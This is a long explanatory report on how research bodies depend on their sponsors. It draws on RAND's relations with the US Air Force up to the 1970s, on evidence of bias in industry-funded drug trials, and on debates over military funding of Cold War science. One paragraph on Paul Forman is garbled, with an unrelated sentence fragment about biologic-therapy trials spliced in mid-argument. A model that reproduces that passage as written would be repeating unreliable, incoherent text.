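# How research institutions reduce dependence on their sponsors, from RAND to AI safety

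## What is sponsor dependence, and how does it shape research?

The people who pay for research usually care how it turns out. Some institutions have many funders, while others draw nearly all of their income from one. The best-known case of the latter is the RAND Corporation, the American organisation that became the model for the modern think tank. The US Air Force supplied most of RAND's money until 1962, although its founding contract called for "independent objective analyses", as Hounshell (1997) recounts in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*. AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, is in a comparable position today, since a few philanthropists and the AI companies themselves pay for much of the work. Institutions and their critics have tried or proposed remedies including more funders, disclosure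 of financial ties, outside review and public money. People often confuse the complaint that a research body needs its sponsor with the complaint that it does what the sponsor wants, and judging these remedies requires separating the two.

In this report, a sponsor is whoever pays for research and can decide whether to keep paying. Sponsor dependence means that a research body cannot survive or work without a particular sponsor's money, data or access. Sponsor influence is the effect of a sponsor's interests on questions, methods, findings or publication. Anyone with the accounts and contracts can usually establish dependence. Influence is harder to establish because it requires comparing the research with what the same people would have done under a different sponsor.

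A laboratory can depend entirely on a sponsor without being influenced by it. Suppose a laboratory of ten people tests one city's drinking water and gets all its income from the city's water utility. It would close within months if the utility stopped paying. But wrong results would bring the utility lawsuits and sick customers, so the utility wants accurate ones, and the laboratory reports what any other competent laboratory would. That could change, even with the same staff, if the utility's own pipes became the suspected source of lead, because the utility would then prefer a particular answer.

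### How a sponsor's interests reach the research

The most ordinary channel is the choice of questions. Oreskes (2020), in *Science on a Mission*, traced it through American oceanography, where the US Navy was the dominant funder. The Navy wanted to know how sound travels under water and how to salvage things lost at sea. It had little use for marine biology, and the field largely neglected the subject. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in their review of *Science on a Mission*, pick out an awkward consequence: scientists had little incentive to study what the Navy's own technology did to underwater life. Nobody needed to suppress a finding of harm, since hardly anyone was looking for one. The gap became visible when oceanographers proposed to measure the ocean's temperature with sound, and public pressure forced them to investigate the effects on marine mammals first. (The Navy's priorities also paid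 off scientifically at times. Deep-sea work that it funded for its own purposes led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents.)

When sponsors shape research questions, they also shape the assumptions researchers start from. Sonar works badly in the thermocline, a layer where water temperature changes quickly with depth, so the Navy paid for research on it. Oceanographers then came to treat the thermocline as central to the deep ocean's circulation. The Navy's problem had directed their attention to something real that almost everyone else had ignored. In drug research, the assumptions can favour the sponsor. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, lists the choices open to a company that designs a trial of its own product: which rival treatment to compare it with, at what dose, in which patients, for how long, and what counts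 as success. Each choice can bias the result even if it is defensible.

Researchers may also depend on a sponsor for something other than money, such as access to data. The Navy classified much of the data on the ocean floor and cleared only US citizens to see it. According to Watkins and Ohnesorge, this secrecy slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, because the scientists who had the data could not discuss it with the rest of the field. Some oceanographers got round the rules by publishing maps that showed the overall shape of the ocean floor but deliberately left out the detail. A second funder would not have solved this problem, because the data would still have been classified.

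People tend to think first of sponsors' control over publication. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* recounts a crude example, in which a company tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine was no better than placebo. More often the sponsor doesn't need to block anything, because it controls the writing. Sismondo describes trials that companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up, with limited opportunities for the academics named as authors to contribute. Companies can then leave unwelcome trials unpublished.

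Hopes of renewed funding and concerns about their careers influence researchers earlier, without any threat. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes two American heart researchers, Robert Winkle and Joel Morganroth. Around 1980 both were enthusiastic about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and drug companies funded both. They measured success by whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes days or weeks to establish, instead of by whether patients lived, which takes years. Then Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and published prolifically. Researchers in his position went on to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on the advisory panels of the US drug regulator. Younger cardiologists could see that testing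 the drugs more rigorously might lose them funding, even if no company told them so.

The same episode also suggests that sponsors can shape research even if no one draws that lesson, by choosing researchers for the views they already hold. Morganroth could honestly say that industry money had not changed his mind; the companies had picked him because of what he already thought. His side's method became the field's default, even among researchers with no industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Estimates put the toll at tens of thousands of deaths or more.

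To check that selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists whom money cannot sway. In each round every scientist tests whichever of two treatments currently looks better, shares the results with colleagues, and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Treatment A (no drug) succeeds with probability p_A = 0.5 and treatment B (the drug) with p_B = 0.45, so A is truly better. But methods differ. Scientist i's own success rate with B is a draw from a normal distribution centred on p_B with variance σ². A company funds scientist i only if

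p_B,i > p_B + T, with T = 0.03,

that is, only if i's method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. Funding adds F trials a round to that scientist's output. Now and then a scientist leaves, and the newcomer copies the methods of an existing scientist with a probability proportional to that scientist's output. Someone who runs 75 trials a round and receives F = 100 more is therefore over twice as likely as an unfunded equal to train the next arrival.

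In these simulations, the community settled on the better treatment less often when the company was present, and less often still as F rose, even though every scientist reported results honestly. The company needs scientists' methods to vary, because if σ² is zero there is no flattering method to fund. Variation in methods also misled some communities without a company, so the effect of funding has to be judged by comparing communities with and without it at the same σ². One weakness is that the simulated company knows each scientist's true success rate in advance. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, removed that assumption by making the company learn from experience whom to fund, and the bias still appeared. These models show that selection is enough to mislead a field, but not how much of any real bias it explains.

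The same logic plausibly applies to hiring within an institute. If one with a single sponsor recruits people who find that sponsor's problems interesting and its premises reasonable, and promotes the productive ones, its staff can end up sincerely agreeing with the sponsor. Nobody then needs to pressure the researchers, so an inquiry into whether anyone did will find nothing.

### The evidence from drug trials

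Medicine has the best measurements of how results vary with who pays. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. For the 2017 version, Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies funded by others, and pooled the comparisons where they could.

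| Outcome, industry-sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms, where the interval is too wide to support any claim. Sponsored and independent studies did not differ on most of the usual marks of a badly run trial, such as poor randomisation or loss of patients, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing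 who gets which treatment). This may be the review's most useful finding for anyone designing a remedy, because a reviewer with a standard checklist would not have caught the problem.

The review establishes that sponsorship is associated with favourable results. Lundh and colleagues go further and write that sponsorship "leads to" such results. Sismondo draws the same conclusion, arguing that other funders have no consistent bias. That argument seems too quick, because companies may fund trials of drugs that really are better, or test their drugs against weaker ones, and either practice would raise the ratio even if every trial were conducted honestly.

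Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor, made by Wyeth, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved (an increase of 0.17 standard deviations, on an average advantage of 0.35). Measurable differences in trial design explained almost none of this effect. Unpublished trials explained between about half and 90% of it, depending on how many missing trials one assumes, though Oostrom treats those figures as rough.

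In this area of medicine, there is good evidence that sponsors influence research, mostly through publication. The pattern does not hold for all drug research. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, reported larger benefits when industry did not sponsor them. The 1.27 figure also may not apply to think tanks, because a drug company profits from one particular answer and often runs the trial itself. An air force or a foundation may want to know the truth, at least on most questions, and may leave the work to the researchers.

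### Did military money distort American physics?

The closer historical parallel to RAND is university physics in the early Cold War, and historians disagree about it. The historian Paul Forman opened the argument in 1987 with a long article whose budget figures give a clear measure of dependence. Kaiser (2020), in a lecture at MIT, reviews those figures. Funding for basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in about 15 years, and defence-related agencies provided 96% of the academic part in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Those agencies include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. The defence share rose even though the United States had set up a civilian funder, the National Science Foundation, in 1950.

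Forman inferred influence as well. On the summary in *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*

In a review of 157 trials from 2018 to 2020, industry-funded trials still had positive results more often than the rest. Medicine can make that comparison because both kinds of trial exist, but Forman had almost no academic physics without defence money to compare with the physics he studied. According to La Vie des idées (2022), he claimed that military funding radically changed the character of the physical sciences, leading physicists to pursue technical feats and gadgets instead of an understanding of nature's laws. Stuart Leslie extended the argument in a 1993 book on MIT and Stanford.

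Two other historians, Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger, replied that Leslie had shown that physics grew, not that it changed direction. To claim that money diverted physics, one has to know how the field would otherwise have developed, and in their view Leslie had not shown that. They thought that defence money had generously supplemented what physicists were already doing. Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics* describes a discipline that flourished and diversified under defence patronage, in high-energy particle physics as well as in fields of direct military use, such as microelectronics.

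Later case studies support both sides. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) looks at quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields on which the distortion thesis relies most, and reports that the same scientists who worked on military devices also pursued foundational questions. Its main example is one physicist, Marlan Scully, which is weak evidence of how a whole discipline spent its time. On the other side, according to Physics Today, the historian Benjamin Wilson argued in 2015 that the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics. But a new field could either add to physics or divert effort from it, depending on what its founders would have done otherwise.

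That last question remains unresolved, and more archival work may not settle it, because there is no comparison case in which the United States funded its physicists differently. Still, the two sides are closer than they sound. Both accept that the money changed how much physics was done. They disagree about its effect on which questions physicists asked, and there is little suggestion that physicists reported false answers. Forman's side seems to have the stronger case on the choice of questions in at least some fields. The neglect of marine biology that Oreskes describes in oceanography is a more concrete example than any in the physics debate.

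### Three tests

Watkins and Ohnesorge conclude that where one funder dominates, scientists' own accounts of their motives are poor evidence. In Oreskes's history, oceanographers liked to say that they had "painted their projects blue", presenting pure science as naval work to get the money. Oreskes argues that they did the reverse and "painted their projects white", presenting work that military interests had shaped as though curiosity alone had driven it. Some may have deceived themselves, while others shared the Navy's anti-communism and took its priorities for granted.

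Conduct is better evidence, and three questions about it can be put to any research body and to any remedy:

1. Did the body study questions that its sponsor would not have chosen?
2. Did it publish findings against the sponsor's interest?
3. Did it survive the sponsor's displeasure?

Each test should be applied with some strictness. Under the first, a broad contract that permits free choice counts for little until someone uses it to study an unwelcome topic. Under the second, the finding has to harm the sponsor in some way; a report that embarrasses the sponsor's rival does not qualify. Under the third, the sponsor must have cut the money or credibly threatened to, and the body must have survived with its work intact. An institute that keeps its grant by withdrawing the offending report fails this test.

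A research body may never face any of these situations, and many have long and cordial relations with their sponsors. Such a body may be independent, if its sponsor wants the truth and has so far found it convenient. But the relationship would look the same if researchers avoided sore subjects, or if the staff had been selected to suit the sponsor's preferences. Morganroth's dealings with the drug companies appear to have been untroubled for years. Harmony is about as likely under thorough influence as under none, so it is very little evidence of either. The water laboratory would have had no disputes with its utility until someone suspected the pipes, and that record would not help predict what it would report next.

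## How far did RAND depend on the Air Force before 1966?

RAND's first twenty years provide evidence on all three tests. RAND began in March 1946 as Project RAND, a $10 million research contract that the Army Air Forces, soon to become the US Air Force, gave to the Douglas Aircraft Company. Under its loose terms, RAND was to study "the broad subject of air warfare" and recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities". In a talk of about 1955, a RAND official explained that both sides read "preferred" as an economist would, to mean the bomber or tactic that did a given job at the lowest cost or did the most with a given budget. This left RAND a good deal of room to decide which jobs were worth examining. According to RAND's anniversary volume, *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), the founders had intended this freedom. They wanted analysts to work closely with the Air Force,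 keep clear of its doctrine, and choose their own subjects as far as possible.

### From Douglas to an independent corporation

Placing the project inside Douglas created a conflict of interest, because Douglas wanted to sell aircraft to the Air Force while one of its divisions advised the Air Force on what it needed. At first a council of executives from several aircraft companies oversaw the work. By 1948, as Hounshell recounts, Douglas's managers had concluded that the apparent conflict was hurting their chances of winning Air Force contracts. RAND's researchers also disliked working in a company built around products. RAND became an independent non-profit corporation on 14 May 1948, and Douglas handed over the contract on 1 November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. RAND was no longer part of a company with aircraft to sell, but the Air Force was still its paying client.

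The new corporation needed working capital, and accounts differ on whether the Ford Foundation lent or gave it. In 1948 it was a loan. Hounshell describes a large interest-free loan and a pledge of security to commercial lenders. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, adds that the loan and a bank loan guaranteed by Ford came to $1 million. The claim that Ford made a grant probably refers to further funding in 1952. SourceWatch's *RAND Corporation* quotes a passage saying that Ford gave RAND $1 million that year, whereas Philanthropy Roundtable describes an enlarged loan to help RAND diversify its research. SourceWatch is the weaker source, but neither is strong enough to settle the question.

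The Ford Foundation's money got the corporation started and helped it put up its own building in Santa Monica, California, but could not have replaced the Air Force contract. The foundation also had ties to RAND. Rowan Gaither, a founder of RAND, headed the foundation at one time, as Frank Stanton recalled in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006). Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, chaired RAND's board from 1961 to 1967.

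Figures for the Air Force's share of RAND's income are patchy. Until 1948 essentially all of RAND's work came under its Air Force contract. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of RAND's Nuclear Physics Department. The department had received 9% of the research budget in the first half of 1949, so unless it grew a great deal, the commission supplied less than a tenth of that budget. By the mid-1950s RAND also ran some private research, paid for largely from its earnings on government contracts.

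The Air Force probably supplied around nine-tenths of RAND's income through the 1950s and a smaller share from about 1961, though how much smaller is unclear. Stanton told Columbia University Libraries that RAND began his chairmanship with "a hundred per cent" Air Force support and ended it with less. The starting figure is a little too high, because RAND also received atomic money, and his memory for such details was imprecise (he was unsure which aircraft company had held the first contract). Time's *Top Hand at Rand* reported in 1966 that 95% of RAND's effort had gone into military research, but that includes work for other parts of the Pentagon.

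### Who chose the questions?

On paper, RAND set its own research programme through a committee of its director, associate directors and division chiefs. Stanton could not remember the Air Force ever forbidding a study. But he also said that RAND generally discussed its ideas with the Air Force first, so that the service knew what it was paying for. RAND might therefore have dropped unwelcome proposals before the Air Force had to forbid them.

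According to the talk of about 1955, the Air Force had asked its main staff agencies to list long-range problems suitable for RAND, and RAND found that it was already studying most of them or had scheduled the work. The speaker offered this as proof that RAND understood the Air Force's needs, and it may well have been. One would also expect this overlap if RAND's researchers had adopted the Air Force's priorities as their own.

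The Air Force could also get RAND to do work it was reluctant to take on. When asked for logistics research, RAND replied that it had almost no competence in the field and recommended giving the work to someone else. The Air Force pressed, and RAND set up a logistics programme, which the Air Force soon wanted to expand faster than RAND had planned.

Still, RAND did much research that the Air Force would not have ordered. Its mathematicians developed game theory and dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that unfold in stages. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote an early chess program there, along with the General Problem Solver, one of the first attempts at artificial intelligence. On this evidence RAND passes the first test, but only in its easier form, because the Air Force had no reason to object to such research.

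The staff also shared the Air Force's basic premises about the Cold War. In 1951 Nathan Leites, a fervent anti-Bolshevik at RAND, published *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, which deduced rules of Soviet conduct from the writings of Lenin and Stalin. One rule was that the Party must always try to gain control of any country, however backward. Hounshell spent four years researching RAND, and every researcher from the 1950s he came across praised Leites and the book. Selective hiring or the mood of the time could explain this agreement, and it would be hard to separate the two now.

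### Findings the Air Force disliked

RAND's first big disagreement with the Air Force was over a study of how best to bomb the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson led the study, and his team finished it in the days after the discovery that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. It used systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole military systems by their costs and effects, and covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated the study. They had wanted it to recommend a bomber that would far outperform existing aircraft, but it recommended large numbers of cheap bombers of the Second World War type.

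The Air Force had some reason to object to the study. The analysis assumed a single strike and looked for the most damage per dollar, and it ignored how little material for atomic bombs the United States then had. Hounshell calls it a debacle. The study is still good evidence that RAND would tell the Air Force something unwelcome, though its conclusions were unreliable. RAND kept its contract and eventually turned to narrower problems.

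RAND's most famous work began in 1951, when the Air Force asked it where to put new overseas bases for its bombers. Air Force planners assumed that they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to get their own bombers off first, so they wanted the locations that would make an American strike most effective. A team under Albert Wohlstetter instead asked which bases would leave enough bombers intact to retaliate after a Soviet surprise attack. It recommended moving bombers back towards the United States, protecting critical facilities against atomic attack, and relying more on long-range aircraft and aerial refuelling. The Air Force would have to abandon or harden many of its overseas bases. According to Carl Builder, a RAND analyst writing in RAND's anniversary volume, this was unpopular with many in the service, and the team made itself more unpopular by pressing its case aggressively.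 The Pentagon eventually gave up the vulnerable bases, saving $1 billion a year according to Time.

The basing study is RAND's best claim to have passed the first two tests, since the team replaced the Air Force's question and then gave an answer that many Air Force officers disliked. But the study went against the Air Force's plans more than its interests. The service was not going to shrink if it had to rely on long-range bombers and tankers, and a bomber force that could survive an attack strengthened the case for the Air Force's central role. Hounshell also warns that historians have written so much about the basing study that it has come to stand for RAND as a whole. The Air Force disliked other work too, including a 1958 study of strategic offensive forces, but we cannot infer from a few famous disputes how RAND's ordinary reports treated the sponsor.

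RAND also delivered most of its unwelcome advice in private, through briefings and classified reports. The Air Force encouraged it to release unclassified results, and by about 1955 it was issuing some 100 unclassified papers a year and had published 16 books. Disagreeing with Air Force policy was more delicate. In 1958 Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist known for arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war, wrote a paper that urged building shelters and hardening missile silos and bomber hangars. His preface implied that one of RAND's research managers was unhappy about the paper's circulation outside the Air Force. Builder, too, describes RAND's managers as proud of its reputation for innovation but nervous about challenging clients. Researchers with a radical idea often had to overcome resistance from their own colleagues and managers before they could argue with the Air Force.

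RAND's influence also sometimes benefited the Air Force. Hounshell says its research and several of its researchers played a key role in promoting the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles on which John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960. The gap did not exist, and belief in it strengthened the case for the missiles the Air Force was building. RAND's researchers may have sincerely believed in it, but an institution that gives its sponsor unwelcome findings, as RAND did about bomber bases, can still be too ready to believe in a threat that makes the sponsor more important.

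### The Viet Cong studies

The Viet Cong Motivation and Morale studies were more favourable to the sponsor. From 1964 RAND interviewed prisoners and defectors to find out what kept the communist insurgents in South Vietnam fighting. The first researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, described a disciplined enemy committed to its cause. Leon Gouré then took over and reported that American air power was wearing down the insurgents' morale. Officials who favoured bombing used Gouré's results to argue for it.

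The Air Force had every reason to welcome such findings, but it had not commissioned them. Gouré, Russo and Scott (1975) prepared *Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study*, which covers the second half of 1965, for two other Pentagon clients. These were the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded new military technology, and International Security Affairs (ISA), the foreign-policy arm of the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian leadership above the armed services. These clients shared the Air Force's stake in the war going well, so working for them did not protect RAND against reaching conclusions that suited the Air Force.

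Gouré's own convictions may explain his optimistic findings better than the contract does. Konrad Kellen, who succeeded him on the project, thought him "extremely partisan" for South Vietnam, according to an interview in Gladwell's *Saigon, 1965*. Kellen worked from the same body of interviews as Gouré and concluded that the Viet Cong would not give up. The project produced both answers, so its sponsors were not dictating the findings. But they could choose which analyst to listen to, and in 1965 Gouré had the larger audience. Mai Elliott argues in *RAND in Southeast Asia* that RAND was not simply an instrument of the US military. That seems right on this evidence, although RAND published the book. On the second test, the early studies count against RAND, and Kellen's work counts partly in its favour.

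### The dispute of 1962

By then RAND had been through its most serious conflict with the Air Force. The conflict began after Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and brought many RAND researchers into the Pentagon. They installed planning and budgeting methods that RAND's economists had developed for the Air Force and that the Air Force had rejected. The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) also became a new customer, paying for more research at RAND, often on lines that the Air Force opposed. RAND's contract with OSD's office of International Security Affairs became a point of dispute. The Air Force had a plausible grievance, because it had spent fifteen years building up expertise that its civilian superiors could now use to overrule it.

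Congress was meanwhile pressing the Air Force to cut back on outside advisers. Some members thought that the government should do such work itself, and aircraft manufacturers complained that non-profit bodies were taking their business. Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, responded in late 1961 with a policy for RAND and four similar corporations, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961) printed in full. Its main demands were these:

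- The corporations would have to coordinate with the Air Force before accepting work from other agencies or from companies.
- Their business affairs would be open to Air Force scrutiny, much like those of an actual Air Force operation.
- The Air Force would review their salaries and limit their fees, the payments they received on top of costs.
- Their boards would be asked to let the Secretary of the Air Force direct what happened to their assets if they closed.

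Zuckert maintained that none of this conflicted with "freedom of thought and independence on technical matters". That was true in a narrow sense, because he did not ask to approve findings. But the first demand would have given the Air Force an early say over RAND's work for OSD, the one client with the money and authority to support research that the Air Force opposed. Some of the five corporations objected that the policy was too severe. Later federal rules for research centers also restrict outside work.

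Zuckert then tried to make RAND comply, but Franklin Collbohm, its president since 1948, refused. Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, met Collbohm to look for a compromise and reported to Zuckert on 28 April 1962. Collbohm had said that RAND would close immediately unless the Air Force gave it what it wanted. After listening for over an hour, Golden told him that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not allow itself the "callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest". The Air Force accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head", as Golden put it.

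Hounshell argues that RAND could win such an argument with its one main customer because the Air Force had become highly dependent on it during the 1950s and valued its work despite the annoyance. The service did not yet have much comparable capability of its own, and Zuckert had conceded in his policy that it placed most of its contracts with these corporations without competition. The timing probably also helped, because McNamara expected the services to defend their budgets with the kind of analysis that RAND had invented. If the Air Force had shut RAND down, it would have lost many of the people best able to supply that analysis, and some of them would presumably have gone to work for McNamara.

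Closing would have destroyed RAND as an institution, but its researchers could have found work elsewhere. Zuckert's policy described salaries as perhaps the hardest problem, because the corporations had to compete with private industry for scientists. Collbohm's threat was therefore more believable than it would have been if RAND's staff had had nowhere else to work.

RAND and the Air Force depended on each other, but for different things. RAND relied on the Air Force for money, secret information and a chance to have its results considered. Senior officers met the trustees and sat in on briefings, and promising younger officers spent time in Santa Monica working on studies. Stanton told Columbia University Libraries that RAND could not get its results considered without relationships at the top. The Air Force relied on RAND for analysis, which gave RAND a strong position only as long as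 the Air Force could not quickly replace that analysis.

Judged strictly, RAND only narrowly passes the third test. It resisted the Air Force's attempt to control it through a tighter contract and kept its terms, which many research bodies could not have done. But Collbohm, not the Air Force, raised the prospect of ending the contract. Nobody found out whether RAND could survive without Air Force money, and Collbohm's threat implied that it could not.

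RAND's work for OSD also alienated the Air Force, which began building systems analysis capabilities largely independent of RAND. That weakened the main source of RAND's bargaining power, and in 1966 RAND decided to diversify into domestic social policy. Collbohm left the same year, at 59. *Time* reported that he had retired, but Johnson writes in *A Litany of Horrors* that he was forced out in the disputes between the Air Force and McNamara. His successor, Henry Rowen, was a RAND veteran who had served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense under McNamara.

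### A year's money in the bank

Stanton thought RAND needed a better defence than the threat to close. He told Columbia University Libraries that a group of very bright people would inevitably offend the military or some other part of the government, which might then cut off the money. He was confident that the government would eventually restore it, so he thought RAND needed enough in the bank to run for "a solid year" without government funding. He lobbied the Pentagon to pay a little extra on each job so that RAND could build up this reserve.

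RAND could build a reserve only from its fee, which the Air Force set, because a contract that only reimburses costs leaves nothing to save. Zuckert's policy allowed some use of fees for working capital and for independent research, which the Air Force was to encourage within reasonable bounds, but it did not allow for a reserve close to a year's running costs. If RAND had also accepted the clause about assets on closure, the Air Force could have decided what happened to the reserve, which was meant to protect RAND if it displeased the Air Force.

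RAND already had a fund of this kind when Stanton became chairman, and he told Columbia University Libraries that he managed to add "a little extra money". RAND spent the money on studies that it considered valuable but that the Air Force did not necessarily see the value of. Stanton said the Air Force was often delighted with the results because they dealt with matters it had not thought of. He was sure that some projects had upset the Air Force but could not recall any. The fund gave RAND some choice of questions, which helps with the first test, but there is no sign that it ever approached a year's costs. In his interviews, given decades later, Stanton said that RAND was still trying to raise an endowment of about $50 million and that he was helping to plan the campaign.

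## Did new clients make RAND more independent?

In the mid-1960s RAND's trustees tried to reduce its dependence on the Air Force by finding more sponsors. The Air Force's share of RAND's income fell from about nine-tenths in the 1950s to less than a third by 1977, but it is harder to say whether RAND's research became more independent as a result. RAND's New York institute helps to answer this, because it shared RAND's methods and management but worked for a single city.

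### Why the trustees turned to social research

By the mid-1960s the Air Force had become a less secure customer for RAND because it was building up its own systems analysis after the dispute of 1962. Money from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) was poor protection against that risk. OSD headed the department that included the Air Force, and OSD's demand for analysis owed a lot to one secretary, Robert McNamara.

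Meanwhile, civilian agencies had gained both money and a reason to buy analysis. President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programmes expanded federal spending on poverty, health, education and housing. In August 1965 Johnson also told most federal agencies to adopt the planning and budgeting methods that former RAND researchers had introduced at the Pentagon. Few people knew how to apply these methods, and many of those who did had worked at RAND. RAND could therefore sell civilian agencies much the same kind of analysis it had sold to the military.

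RAND's *Our History* explains the change differently. American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would exploit poverty and injustice in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and researchers who studied those conditions abroad began to notice them at home. This account may well describe how some of the staff became interested in domestic problems, but it leaves out the quarrel with the Air Force and doesn't explain why the trustees acted when they did.

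The board had also changed. The list of former trustees in RAND's 1976–77 annual report shows that several founding members left between 1957 and 1963. Among those who joined from 1961 to 1963 were Philip Graham, the publisher of the Washington Post; Don Price, a Harvard dean who studied government; James Perkins, soon to be president of Cornell University; and William Hewlett, the electronics manufacturer. They had less reason than the founders to think of RAND as an arm of the Air Force. The board still had military ties, however, since Lauris Norstad, a retired Air Force general, joined in 1963.

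The date of the decision is uncertain because David Jardini, the historian who has studied the diversification most closely, gives two. His chronology dates it to 1965. According to the abstract of his research grant, reproduced by Grantome, the trustees voted on 14 July 1966 to end RAND's exclusively military focus. The abstract is the earlier account, written before he had finished his research, so the chronology could be a correction. But the exact day suggests that the abstract draws on a record of a board meeting, and the summer of 1966 fits the change of president that year. Most likely, the trustees settled on the direction during 1965 and formally adopted it in July 1966.

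Collbohm had kept nearly all of RAND on military work and was unlikely to carry this out, so his departure removed an obstacle. Henry Rowen, who succeeded him in 1967, came from the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that was pressing civilian agencies to adopt RAND's methods. He told Time that there was "a great need" for better analysis of public policy and that "Rand can do it", but insisted that RAND would remain important in defence planning.

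### Where the money came from

There is no continuous series of RAND's income by client for these years. The available figures use different denominators, but they are good enough to show the direction of change.

| Year | Main sources of RAND's income |
|---|---|
| About 1960 | Air Force: about 90% of income |
| 1967 | Defense Department (including the Air Force) and NASA: over 90% of contracts |
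| 1976–77 | Air Force: 29% of contract and grant revenue, leaving out money passed to subcontractors |
| 2022 | OSD and other national security agencies: 17% of revenue. Department of Health and Human Services: 16% |
| 2025 | All US federal agencies together: 92% of US contract and grant revenue |

The 1967 figure shows that little had changed by the time Rowen arrived. RAND had added military and space clients to the Air Force, but hardly any others. It then moved quickly into civilian work. In the year to October 1977, according to RAND, domestic and national security research each took about half of its effort. The Air Force contract was still the largest, but it brought in $10 million of the $34.4 million total.

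More than 40 bodies each paid RAND over $50,000 that year, including the State of California, the Dutch public works agency and seven private foundations, but four federal agencies supplied 64% of its revenue through three contracts and one grant. About a third of its domestic work went into two long experiments, one on housing allowances and the other on health insurance. RAND now depended on a handful of sponsors instead of one, and nearly all of them drew their budgets from Congress.

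The same is true today on a larger scale. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 show total revenue of $555.7 million, including $426.2 million from contracts and grants. The federal government provided 92% of the American part of that, up from 89% the year before. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, lists RAND's contract revenue as $171.0 million from defence and $91.8 million from civilian agencies.

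Whether these clients count as one sponsor or many depends on who is displeased. An Air Force general annoyed by a report cannot stop the health department's payments, and neither of those two blocks of clients supplied as much as a fifth of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2022, according to RAND figures cited by InfluenceWatch. A hostile president or Congress, however, could put pressure on nearly all of these clients at once.

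Private donors now make RAND somewhat less dependent on its other sponsors. Contributions nearly tripled in a year, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million. But donors restricted about three-quarters of the new money to particular purposes or periods, and one donor accounted for about 68% of the gifts promised but not yet paid. Private money can also raise suspicions of influence, as Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND for AI research have.

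### Which came first?

RAND's trustees voted to look for civilian clients only after relations with the Air Force had soured. This suggests that RAND diversified because of the break, so the fall in the Air Force's share does not necessarily show that its influence fell.

RAND also showed much of its independence, in the study of bomber bases and its refusal in 1962, while it still got most of its money from the Air Force. Diversification came later, so it cannot explain those acts, and it may have been partly a substitute for bargaining power that RAND was losing.

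The new clients may still have made a difference. By 1977 the Air Force could no longer have closed RAND by ending its contract, and a manager deciding whether to release an unwelcome report would presumably have known that. The income figures can't show whether this changed the research. That would require comparing RAND's reports for the Air Force on similar subjects from before and after 1967, to see whether the later ones more often went against the service.

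People kept moving between RAND and its sponsors after it took on new clients. During 1977 RAND's senior vice president for national security, John White, left to become an assistant secretary of defense. His replacement, Stephen Lukasik, had directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, one of RAND's clients. Donald Rumsfeld, who had just been Secretary of Defense, also joined the board. Such appointments bring knowledge and access, and none is sinister in itself. But if sponsors influence research partly through who gets hired, adding clients in other fields does not remove that influence.

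RAND's methods also stayed the same. The Jardini abstract calls it ironic that techniques devised to think about nuclear war became weapons in the war on poverty. Systems analysis requires someone to specify what a system is for and how to measure its success. RAND had difficulty doing this in its studies of bombers in the 1950s, and again when it began to study fire engines.

### The New York City-RAND Institute

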